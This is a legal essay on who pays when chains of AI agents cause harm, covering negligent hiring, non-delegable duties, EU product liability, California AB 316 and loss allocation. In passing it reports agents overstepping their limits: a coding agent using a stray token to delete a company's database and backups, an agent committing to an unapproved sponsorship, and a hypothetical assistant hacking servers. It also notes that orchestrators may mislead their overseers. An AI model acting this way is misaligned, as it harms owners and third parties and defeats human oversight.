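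Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his stopped vehicle at the side of a road in Illinois. A broker, C.H. Robinson, had chosen the carrier, Caribe Transport. Montgomery said that Caribe had only a "conditional" federal safety rating, partly because of problems with its drivers' qualifications and its crash rate, and that Robinson should have known it was dangerous. Robinson replied that a federal statute deregulating the industry barred the claim. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed, though Montgomery still had to prove that Robinson had been careless.

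Justice Kavanaugh thought the case was close. He accepted that brokers often cannot judge objectively which carriers are safer, and that consumers would end up paying for the lawsuits and insurance. But a broker sometimes learns that a carrier is unsafe, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to act on what it knows. He expected brokers to win if they had acted reasonably and used reputable carriers.

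How much a hirer has to check a contractor depends a good deal on the hirer's own business. In *Mavrikidis v. Petullo*, a New Jersey service station had hired a paving contractor whose truck hit a motorist. The contractor's people had suspended licences and uninsured trucks, but the station's owner did not know this. The state's supreme court did not require him to check, reasoning that this would put a "very onerous burden" on people who hire contractors and hurt new contractors trying to find work.

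The New Jersey Supreme Court expected more of a waste haulier in *Puckrein v. ATI Transport, Inc* (2006). Browning-Ferris had hired World Carting to take glass residue from Brooklyn to Newark, and World Carting passed the load to ATI. ATI's tractor-trailer was unregistered and uninsured and had seriously defective brakes. It killed Kevin and Alecia Puckrein. The court held that a haulier's basic competence includes a valid licence, registration and insurance, and that a company whose main business is moving materials by road must take reasonable care to ask about them. It reinstated the family's complaint and sent the case back for trial, as Foti (2007) reports in *Liability for Negligent Hiring of an Incompetent For-Hire Motor Carrier*.

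By this reasoning, O has more to check than the wholesaler does, because O's business is engaging and directing other companies' agents. A wholesaler that wants its bills corrected is more like the service station.

### When software does the choosing

An orchestrator can pick S in milliseconds without anybody at O knowing, but the firm still has to find a person who was careless earlier. Suppose an engineer at O wrote a rule in March that made the orchestrator prefer the cheapest agent whose card mentions payments, and the orchestrator picked S in October. The careless act was writing the rule. It is arguably worse than one bad hire, since the orchestrator will choose badly for every customer until somebody changes the rule.

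If the wholesaler's manager switched off O's list of approved suppliers to save money, the carelessness was the manager's. Both companies could be at fault if O offered that option without a warning.

Speed is not much of an excuse. A program can check a licence number or an insurance certificate faster than a haulier's clerk can, provided that somebody keeps a reliable register of them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes independent certification of companies that provide AI agents, with insurance or a bond for the high-risk ones. Until such a register exists, the orchestrator may have only S's own card to go on. O could then restrict it to suppliers whose agents O's staff have tested on invented accounts. (S might change its model the day after the test, so O would also have to insist on notice of changes.)

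*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that a principal's liability already extends to how it selects, trains and oversees an agent, and suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. It also considers holding an agent built for one field to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. But rich developers might then avoid specialised products, leaving O to choose among smaller companies with less reliable ones, the kind of supplier that worried Lady Hale.

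### Tasks, information and the head agent

Choosing a good supplier does not help much if the task does not suit it. According to Gabison and Xian, a principal's most important decision is which tasks to delegate and to what kind of agent. They think a principal may be liable for carelessly giving a task to an unsuitable agent, but usually not for delegating too many tasks.

Each handoff might look reasonable by itself even though the whole run was reckless. Suppose a run uses thirty worker agents, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. A court ought therefore to consider the total risk when it decides how closely someone should have supervised the agents.

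The amount of supervision an AI agent needs depends on what could go wrong. Gabison and Xian say that an agent that designs a public library, then selects and orders the materials, needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. But supervision gets harder further down the chain. A human overseer may communicate only with the head agent (the orchestrator), while the agents below it deal with one another. The principal then knows too little about each of those agents to judge the risk.

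The principal also becomes more vulnerable to manipulation by the head agent. Language models sometimes give evaluators the answers they want to hear, and can induce false beliefs. If the wholesaler's manager sees only the orchestrator's report that every debit matched the list, the manager cannot discover the extra debit. Careful supervision therefore needs a source that the orchestrator does not write, such as the bank's record of the debits.

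Gabison and Xian expect that courts may sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself when a system is too complex or opaque to examine. In practice, this would turn negligence into something close to strict liability. The inference would help the firm most where O and S know a lot about what happened and the firm knows almost nothing.

### The first limit in Case B

In Case B the list was correct, and S's agent debited an extra account. To succeed on careless selection, the firm would have to show that S was unfit for the work, that O knew or should have known this, and that the unfitness caused the loss. If three earlier customers had publicly complained that S's agent debited accounts they had not listed, the firm would have a good argument. If S had a clean record, O would have chosen S even after a careful check, so the claim would fail.

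A claim for careless instruction is more promising because it does not depend on S's history. Somebody gave S's agent broader permissions than the job required. If nobody had arranged for the run to stop when a debit of $1,000,000 did not match the list, that omission could similarly be the basis of a claim for careless supervision.

The firm's difficulty is that it lost only money. In *Montgomery*, the Court described a duty to hire carefully for work "carrying a risk of physical harm", and section 409 and its exceptions also concern physical harm. An American court might recognise a similar duty for payments, but the firm could not assume that it would.

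### Brakes and swimming lessons

Sometimes the hirer has to pay even though it chose, instructed and supervised the contractor with care. In these cases its duty is non-delegable, which means the hirer can hand over the work but stays liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held a driver liable for a brake failure even though it accepted that she had not been negligent. Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she pulled up behind Kathleen Maloney at a traffic light. A garage had overhauled them three months earlier and installed a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. A mechanic could have spotted the fault, but Rath had no reason to suspect it.

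Maloney had also asked the court to make motorists strictly liable for brake failures. Chief Justice Traynor refused because later cases would be more complicated. For example, a car's brakes might fail when the stop light of the car in front had also failed, so that the driver behind got no warning to use the handbrake. It would then be unclear who was strictly liable to whom, and a similar problem arises in a pipeline of AI agents. Traynor thought only the legislature could work out a strict liability scheme in enough detail.

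A non-delegable duty is narrower, since the victim must still show that somebody was careless. Traynor based Rath's duty partly on section 423 of the restatement, which covers activities that threaten "serious bodily harm or death" unless the equipment is in good order, and partly on section 424, which covers safety precautions required by statute. In *Clark v. Dziabas*, also from 1968, a brake line failed at a badly soldered joint, and nobody knew who had soldered it. The California Supreme Court explained that to escape liability, an owner must show that no employee or contractor who worked on the brakes was negligent.

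*Woodland* arose from a school swimming lesson in Essex in July 2000, in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury. The council ran the school, but the swimming teacher and the lifeguard came from a contractor. The girl said that both had been negligent. Two lower courts had ruled that the council could not be liable for them, and the UK Supreme Court disagreed. Leaving aside cases about highways and hazardous work, Lord Sumption found five features in the decisions that impose a non-delegable duty:

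1. The claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. A relationship that existed before the accident puts the claimant in the defendant's care, so that the defendant has a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses somebody else.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is part of that duty, along with the care and control of the claimant that go with it.
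5. The contractor was negligent in that very function and not in something incidental to it.

The council's duty extended to the people its contractor supplied, so adding a second link to the chain did not end it. But Sumption distinguished performing a function from arranging it. A council that only has to arrange transport to school is not liable for a taxi firm's carelessness. O would therefore like its terms to say that it arranges payments and does not make them.

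Lady Hale compared three girls injured in similar swimming lessons. The first attends an expensive private school that uses another school's pool, the second attends a council school with its own swimming staff, and the third attends a small state-funded school that hires a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, only the first two could sue their schools. She doubted that an ordinary person would see the sense in that difference.

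### The second limit in Case B

The firm would almost certainly fail under *Woodland*. It is a business, not a patient or a child, it was never in anyone's care, and neither O nor the wholesaler had undertaken to protect it. These facts weigh against the firm even though it had no control over who made the debits, and making them was the very function that S took on.

*Maloney* helps a little more, but a wrong debit does not threaten bodily harm. If a statute required specified checks before a company debited an account, the firm would have an argument under section 424, although the section is about safety and a court might confine it to physical danger. The firm could also argue that automated debits are inherently dangerous. But businesses routinely debit accounts without harming anybody, and the court in *Mavrikidis* repeated that the danger must be in the activity itself at all times,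 as when a contractor demolishes a building right beside another one.

Existing law may cover an agent that deletes records more readily than one that moves money. Suppose a clinic's pipeline engages an outside agent to tidy its files, and the agent deletes a patient's allergy record. The patient depends on the clinic, which took on her care before the deletion, and keeping her records is arguably part of that care. Sumption also cited a case in which Lord Denning held that a business looking after someone else's goods must see that they get proper care, whoever handles them. A judge could extend that duty to files that a customer has entrusted to a company, though this would not help the outside firm, which had entrusted nothing to the wholesaler.

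### Whether the deployer should keep the duty

A legislature could go further and make some actions the deployer's responsibility, whichever company's agent performs them. It would need to define those actions, and *Acting with AI* has a workable test. The paper says an AI agent should get a person's confirmation before doing anything irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders. It cites Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The paper argues that setting the goal did not authorise that expense, and that the blame would normally lie with the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments unchecked, not with the user.

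Traynor's reasons for making Rath pay mostly fit the wholesaler. It benefits from the debits, and it can buy insurance and treat the premium as a cost of collecting its debts. The firm can easily find the wholesaler, because the money was debited to pay the wholesaler's bills. The wholesaler would be liable for its own clerk's carelessness, and the duty would stop it from escaping that liability by outsourcing the clerk's job.

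Traynor also noted that a car owner selects the mechanic and can demand an indemnity, a promise to cover the loss. This reasoning fits the wholesaler less well, because it never chose S and has no contract with S. But the wholesaler did choose O, and could require O to indemnify it for losses caused by any supplier O engages.

However, S was much better placed to prevent the extra debit. *Delegation Rights* would put responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk, and makes an agent's provider primarily responsible when the agent goes beyond its task. Gabison and Xian also warn that if only the orchestrator is liable, nobody has a reason to improve the agents below it. A non-delegable duty largely avoids these problems because S stays liable for its own negligence. The wholesaler becomes an additional defendant and can try to pass the loss down the chain.

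Lord Sumption worried about "the exception … eating up the rule", and did not think a high degree of risk was enough to make a duty non-delegable. If a non-delegable duty covers a wrong debit, it is hard to see why it would not also cover a wrong delivery or a libellous email. A short statutory list of actions would limit the exception better than a general test of danger, though any list will omit something that later turns out to matter.

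Such a duty would make buyers of AI services liable only when someone was careless, whereas an insurer pays regardless. This answers what would be the most common complaint, that the duty makes every buyer an insurer. Suppose that pipelines working for the wholesaler wrongly debit ten outsiders in a year, and that supplier carelessness caused four of those debits. The wholesaler would have to compensate those four victims. The other six would get nothing under this duty, nor would the firm in Case C. Even in Case B, the firm would need to find a careless person at S.

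The complaint is partly right, though. Much like the first bank under the New York rule, the wholesaler would be guaranteeing that suppliers it has never heard of are careful and can pay. That is too much to ask of the man who ordered the cake, so the duty should apply only to businesses, and only to the listed actions. A small business might still find the insurance expensive. If O will not indemnify it and it cannot find affordable insurance, it can have an employee approve any debit to an account that is not on the list.

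## Product rules and AI statutes that reach the whole chain

Even a non-delegable duty doesn't help the outside firm in Case C, because no contractor was careless. Product liability is strict, so the victim of a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness, and it doesn't matter who was directing whom.

### Parts that work separately and fail together

If a car's brakes fail because a supplier made them badly, an injured driver can usually claim from either the brake maker or the car maker. The car maker can be liable even if it took every care, because it chose the brakes, fitted them and sold the whole car under its own name.

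In Case C, O's orchestrator, S's payments agent and T's lookup tool all worked as documented, and the harm came from combining them. The American rule for this situation is section 5 of the American Law Institute's restatement on product liability (1998). It makes the seller of a sound component liable if the seller substantially took part in integrating the component into another product and the integration made that product defective. O wrote the software that combined the components. S and T had no part in designing the combination, so they would probably escape liability.

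O could reasonably reply, though, that it sold an orchestrator and not a pipeline. A car maker chooses its brake supplier long before it sells the car, and can test the brakes on that model. Nobody designed or tested the wholesaler's pipeline. The orchestrator engaged S during the run, S's agent called T's tool, and the same combination may never occur again. The wholesaler would say that it manufactured nothing, so a court could find that the pipeline was a defective product but that nobody had manufactured it.

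An American court might not apply product liability to AI agents at all. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that product liability developed for physical goods, which makes it awkward to apply to agents. American product law also generally excludes purely financial losses.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes the doubt about software by defining it as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the definition applies whether the software is installed on the customer's machine or the customer uses it over the internet as a service. The Directive therefore covers O's program whether O sold it to the wholesaler or ran it for the wholesaler, a distinction that mattered a good deal under towage and agency law.

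A directive sets requirements for member states' laws, so a victim will sue under the national law that implements it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass those laws, which will cover products that reach the market from that day on. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive of 1985 covered only products that reached the market before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December", and the correction appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026. An orchestrator that O launched in November 2026 stays under the old directive unless O later modifies the orchestrator substantially.

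A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to connect to it. This test suits Case C well because an orchestrator exists to connect other companies' agents and tools, and O could have expected some of them to number customers differently. A court could find the orchestrator defective because it passed on a bare number without checking how the next company would interpret it, even if every careful supplier did the same.

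O could try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what O actually knew. Anyone who read O's manual alongside T's would have seen the mismatch, so the defence would probably fail. In a negligence case, by contrast, O could argue that no reasonable company compares its manual with thousands of others. (Member states that already refuse manufacturers this defence may go on refusing it, and the others may abolish it for particular kinds of product.)

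Case B is easier because the European Union's recitals state that if a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for any harm the behaviour causes. S could therefore hardly avoid liability by arguing that it never expected its agent to add an account to the list.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

O is liable for a defective component, as well as for its own software, if the component was connected within O's "control". This includes connections that O makes, authorises or consents to. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others.

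O would rely heavily on that passage, since it only gave its orchestrator the ability to read agent cards. But the passage seems to be about a manufacturer that leaves the choice to its customer. Here O's software picked S and the wholesaler made no choice, so a court could reasonably hold that O made the connection itself, at least if O was running the orchestrator.

O's position would be worse if it had advertised outside payments agents as part of its product. The recitals give the example of a smart television sold with the promise of a video application that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television maker and the application's maker are both liable for defects in the application.

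If O is not liable for S's agent, the victim can still claim from S, because the agent is a product too. The maker of a component has a defence similar to the helper tug's. It is not liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. In Case A, S would argue that O's list was such an instruction. But the wording seems to concern one manufacturer telling another how to build a part, so a message between two programs during a run may not count.

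Under the Directive, almost everyone who supplied part of the pipeline can be liable, including manufacturers, importers and distributors. Deployers mostly are not, because the Directive does not cover companies that merely use a product. The wholesaler would count as a manufacturer only if it had written the orchestrator for its own use or substantially modified somebody else's. This at least deals sensibly with free software, since a volunteer who gives code away outside any business is exempt, while a wholesaler that downloads the code and rewrites half of it can be liable as the manufacturer.

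Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can reduce what they owe the victim. But a small software supplier can get the manufacturer that builds in its software to promise not to recover the loss from it. If S were a small company, it would be wise to ask O for that promise.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

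- Once the victim has shown a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The victim need not explain how the AI system works inside.

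The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The disclosure rule applies only between the parties to the case. National law governs disclosure by third parties, so a victim who sued O alone could not use the Directive to get S's records.

### The wrong kind of loss

The Directive would not get the firm its $1,000,000. Only a human being can claim under it, or somebody who takes over a human being's claim, such as an insurer. It also compensates only certain kinds of damage, as these examples show:

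| What a pipeline does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Confuses two patients' numbers, so that one takes the wrong drug and falls ill | Yes |
| Overheats a boiler and damages a family's house | Yes |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| Debits $1,000 from a private person by mistake | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
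| Debits $1,000,000 from a company by mistake | No |

Even if the money in its account counted as property, the firm could not recover it under the Directive, which excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and compensates only human beings.

The patient in the first row might well recover damages even if no company had been careless. Suppose the orchestrator identified patients by a clinic's own numbers and a dispensing agent read them as national health numbers. This is Case C with a drug in place of a debit, and O would probably have to pay because its product was unsafe. The Directive limits this no-fault protection to people's health, belongings and private data.

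The firm keeps whatever claims it has under national law, most of which depend on fault. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. The directive would not have helped the firm in Case C, where there is no fault to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

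### One excuse that no longer works

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, addresses a much narrower problem. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The excuse was already weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had used the excuse successfully. Air Canada had tried a similar argument in British Columbia. Its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02.

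The statute leaves every other defence in place, and claimants must still prove everything they had to prove before. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of any other person or company. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill might keep such evidence out of court, and the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify that it would not. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the Assembly then approved the final version by 78 votes to 0.

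In Case B, therefore, the statute bars S from arguing that its agent debited the extra account by itself. S can still argue that its engineers tested the agent properly, or that O passed on too broad a permission. O may argue that the wholesaler should have required approval for large debits. The wholesaler may argue that it used O's orchestrator and had never heard of S's agent, which is an ordinary argument about causation. The statute bars the same defense for all three and does not help a judge choose among them.

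AB 316's wording covers any number of developers and users, so Srinivasan is a little unfair in complaining that it assumes a simple chain of one developer, one deployer and one user. Its flaw is that it treats them all alike. The statute changes nothing in Case C, because no defendant would want to blame an AI agent that did exactly what its supplier had described.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to the same excuse. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

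Brinsa compares this with an accident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there had a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds. The agent had broken the company's written safety rules, so Ferguson's description does not fit, but it did only what the token allowed. The payments agent in Case B similarly departed from its list while staying within its permissions, and in both cases people had decided how much access to give the agent.

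Ferguson's remarks may affect how the FTC uses its existing powers, though they are not law. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported in October that the agency was planning an industry-wide investigation whose targets include Anthropic. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan considers a company liable under consumer protection law for what its autonomous agents do. However, private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the firm would have to rely on the agency to act.

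Ferguson has also taken a fairly narrow view of suppliers' liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought the supplier of a product with lawful uses should be liable for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer intended. None of the companies in Case C had reason to expect a wrong debit.

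### When everyone took care

IMDA's working group in Singapore discussed accidents of this kind at some length. Its May 2026 paper has no legal force and makes no policy recommendations. The group had more than twenty members, mostly lawyers, from universities, law firms, government and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

A majority of the group thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases involving AI agents, though victims would often struggle to prove their claims. To test this, the group imagined that Alice tells her AI assistant to book a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. She has also told it to ask before doing anything drastic. The agent needs her details, which are in a document on a cloud service that is down for maintenance. It works out that she is asleep and that the class may fill up, so it hacks into the cloud company's servers. The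 company loses money, other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers suffer identity theft.

The members generally agreed that each company could have foreseen that its carelessness would cause some damage. They were less sure that the agent's supplier owed these victims a duty of care, because that might mean owing one to the whole world. The same objection would arise between the outside firm and O and S, neither of which had ever dealt with the firm.

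The group also disagreed about how much to expect of the company that trained the model. Some members thought it should only have to test for general risks, because it cannot anticipate every use. Others thought it should do much more, because it has the most control over how the model behaves.

Members also disagreed about harm that nobody could have foreseen. Hacking a server is arguably too wild an escalation to foresee from an assistant that books classes. Some members answered that everybody knows AI agents do unexpected things, so the companies that sell and use them have accepted the risk. That argument is reasonable for Alice's agent, but it hardly works in Case C, because none of the agents there did anything unexpected. The firm would instead need to argue that companies accept the risk of *combining* agents from strangers, which is plausible.

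Strict liability would avoid these difficulties, and members who favoured it stressed that a victim would no longer have to trace a mistake through several companies' systems. It would still reward careful companies, because they would have fewer accidents to pay for. If better testing cut S's wrong debits from ten a year to two, S would pay for eight fewer. The opponents' objection that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies identically therefore deserves little weight. Their stronger objection was that harm from an AI agent can spread widely and unpredictably, and companies may stay out of a market in which they cannot estimate what they might owe.

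The paper mentions several ways to limit strict liability. A legislature could apply it only to high-risk uses, cap the amount, or restrict it to sales to consumers, which would probably leave the firm out. It could also limit liability to companies within one or two "hops", though IMDA does not explain how to count hops. Counting back from the debit, S is one hop away, O is two and the wholesaler is three, so a two-hop limit would exempt the wholesaler, which started the run.

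Another suggestion is that one company should pay the victim first and then recover the money from the others. That would suit the firm very well, but the members expected that deciding which company should pay first would be complicated. Singapore currently has no such rule, and its product liability laws do not cover losses from AI.

### Proposals in the United States

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers AI agents that go rogue. Some members of Congress want to change that law. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue an AI developer, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

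The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as the news site Transformer explained in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer.

That liability would suit Case B, in which a model chose an account nobody had asked it to debit. Whether it covered Case C would depend on what "unintended" meant, because nobody intended to take the firm's money, but each model did what its developer and user wanted. T might escape liability either way, because a tool that looks up numbers in a register need not contain a model.

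Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants AI companies held responsible for what their systems do and proposes three changes to the law. The gap Rossini emphasises is real in Case B, where the firm would struggle to show that M, which trained the orchestrator's model, had been careless. But making M pay would be an odd way to fill the gap in Case C, because M had never seen T's manual and had no reason to look for it, whereas O could at least have made its orchestrator check what a number meant.

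None of the laws covered in this section and in force in December 2026 would compensate the firm in Case C. To change that, a legislature would have to impose liability without fault and extend it to a business's financial losses. It would have good reason to hesitate over covering financial losses, because a firm that loses $1,000,000 may be unable to pay its suppliers, who may then be unable to pay theirs, and O could end up owing money to hundreds of companies.

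A narrower rule would avoid most of that. It could require a company that collects what it is owed by automated debit to repay any money wrongly taken, even if it was not careless and no longer had the money, but not to compensate anyone for further losses. The wholesaler would owe the firm only $1,000,000, and it would know before each run that it could not owe an outsider more than it debited. If the wholesaler were insolvent, the firm would still lose most of its money unless the law also required insurance.

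## Dividing the loss among several companies

More than one company can be careless in the same run. In Case A, O may have written a poor matching rule, S may have built an agent that ignored a mismatched name, and the wholesaler may have allowed large debits without approval. A court then has to decide how much the firm can collect from each company and what the companies then owe one another.

### From equal shares to shares by fault

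American admiralty courts used to divide the damage from a collision equally among the vessels at fault, even if some were more at fault than others. In *Cenac*, the two tugs and the tanker each bore a third.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975) ended the practice in maritime cases of dividing a loss equally between parties at fault, whatever their shares of the blame. One night in December 1968, the tanker *Mary A. Whalen* was carrying fuel oil past Rockaway Point, outside New York Harbor. The Coast Guard's light on the breakwater was out. The captain had a chart, a searchlight and radar, but he guessed his position, steered for what he thought was open sea and ran onto a sandbar. The trial judge put 75 per cent of the fault on the ship and 25 per cent on the Coast Guard, but the rule required him to split the loss equally. On a repair bill of $100,000,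 the government would have paid $50,000 instead of $25,000.

Defenders of equal shares argued that judges cannot easily compare faults and that a simple rule helps people settle out of court. Justice Stewart replied that every other major maritime nation had managed to compare faults, and that quick settlements do not justify an unfair rule. Judges had sometimes softened the rule by entirely excusing a slightly careless vessel when the other's fault was glaring, but he thought this replaced one unfairness with another. Since 1975, courts have divided the loss in proportion to fault, and they divide it equally only if the faults are equal or they cannot fairly measure them.

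*Reliable Transfer* was a shipowner's claim for damage to its own ship, so the Court did not decide how much a blameless outsider can collect. Admiralty courts already let the owner of damaged cargo recover the full loss from the other ship in a collision, even if the ship carrying the cargo was also at fault. According to a footnote in Stewart's opinion, cargo owners had opposed an international convention that divided damages by fault because it would have ended that right.

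A company that pays more than its share cannot always recover the excess from the others. *Tugs, Stevedores, and the Warranty of Workmanlike Performance* (Davies, 1969) describes *Halcyon*, a 1952 Supreme Court case in which a repair contractor's employee was injured aboard a ship and sued the shipowner. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the contractor and 25 per cent on the shipowner. The Court refused to let the shipowner recover anything from the contractor, because the accident was not a collision and the judges did not want to create a new right of contribution without legislation. Most American states now allow contribution, but their rules vary.

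The Oil Pollution Act provides a more generous example. Foley (2017), in *Fifth Circuit*, reports on a collision between two flotillas on the lower Mississippi that punctured a tank barge. The Act required the barge's owner to pay the spill's victims first, including those who had lost only money. A judge later found the other flotilla's owner 65 per cent at fault. The Fifth Circuit allowed the barge's owner to seek contribution from the other owner even for the purely financial losses, which the victims could not ordinarily have recovered under general maritime law. It could therefore seek $650,000 for every $1,000,000 it had paid.

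IMDA's group worried that contribution claims over AI agents would take a long time because of the technical evidence. But if one company has to pay the victim first, only the companies have to wait for those claims to be resolved.

### One loss, three companies and a shortfall

Suppose the firm in Case A has lost $1,000,000 through no fault of its own, and a court finds O 50 per cent at fault, S 30 per cent and the wholesaler 20 per cent. S owes $300,000 but has only $100,000, so somebody else has to bear the remaining $200,000.

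Under several-only liability, that is the firm. It collects $500,000 from O, $100,000 from S and $200,000 from the wholesaler, or $800,000 in all.

Under joint and several liability, the firm can demand the whole $1,000,000 from O. O then recovers $200,000 from the wholesaler and the $100,000 that S has, and bears $700,000. If the firm instead demands the whole sum from the wholesaler, the wholesaler recovers $500,000 from O and $100,000 from S, and bears $400,000. The wholesaler therefore bears twice as much if the firm chooses to collect from it, although nobody's fault has changed.

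A court can avoid this by spreading the shortfall among the companies that can pay, in proportion to their fault. O and the wholesaler would split the $200,000 in the ratio 50 to 20, so O would owe another $142,857 and the wholesaler another $57,143.

A legislature could also borrow from towage law and make the company in command responsible for the shortfall. If O was the dominant mind, it would bear $700,000 whichever company the firm sued. Towage courts do not go this far, because they use the dominant mind rule to decide who is liable, not who covers for an insolvent helper. There is still a good argument for extending the rule, because O's orchestrator chose S. O could have refused to deal with a supplier that had only $100,000 and no insurance, whereas the wholesaler did not know S was involved.

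| Rule | Firm recovers | O bears | S bears | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $800,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, O pays first | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, wholesaler pays first | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Shortfall spread by fault | $1,000,000 | $642,857 | $100,000 | $257,143 |
| Shortfall on the dominant mind | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

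These figures assume that a court can put a percentage on each company's fault. If it could not, and followed *Reliable Transfer*, each company would owe a third. S would still pay only $100,000, and if O and the wholesaler split the rest equally, each would bear $450,000. O would bear less than in any row of the table and the wholesaler would bear more, so the company most at fault may prefer that nobody can work out what happened.

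### A company with little to lose

Stewart thought that dividing the loss by fault would also prevent accidents, because it most strongly discourages the conduct most likely to cause harm. This deterrent does not work on a company that cannot pay its share.

Suppose S could run an extra check for $2,000 that would cut the chance of the $1,000,000 loss by one percentage point. The check would be worth $10,000 to society. If S had plenty of money and expected to owe 30 per cent of the loss, the check would save it $3,000 on average, so S would run it. But S can lose no more than $100,000, so the check saves it only $1,000 on average, and S skips it.

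Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out the general case. Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. A risk-neutral company that is liable for the whole loss but has assets of only *y* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it takes too little care when *y* is smaller than *h*. With assets of $100,000 and a possible loss of $1,000,000, it ignores nine-tenths of the harm.

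S may also enter a business it should stay out of. If a payments agent earns S $4,000 a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss, the average harm is $10,000 a year. S expects to pay only $1,000 of that, so it keeps selling the service.

Shavell finds that low assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that S would owe the whole loss, and that the check cuts the chance of an accident from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. Under strict liability, S expects to pay $5,000 without the check and $6,000 with it ($4,000 in damages plus $2,000 for the check), so it skips the check. Under negligence, S owes nothing if it took proper care. If the check counts as proper care, S expects to pay $5,000 without it and only the $2,000 cost of the check with it, so it runs the check. Making small suppliers strictly liable could therefore make them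 less careful, which is a problem for those who favour strict liability because it encourages safety.

This advantage of negligence depends on courts finding out that S skipped the check. If victims could prove this only one time in three, S would expect to pay about $1,667 for skipping the check, and would skip it.

One remedy is to make insurance compulsory, because companies like S have little reason to buy enough voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 that buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses it would never have had to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, considers a party in S's position, with $100,000 in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. If the insurer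 could see that S had run the $2,000 check, it would cut the premium by up to $5,000, so S would run the check.

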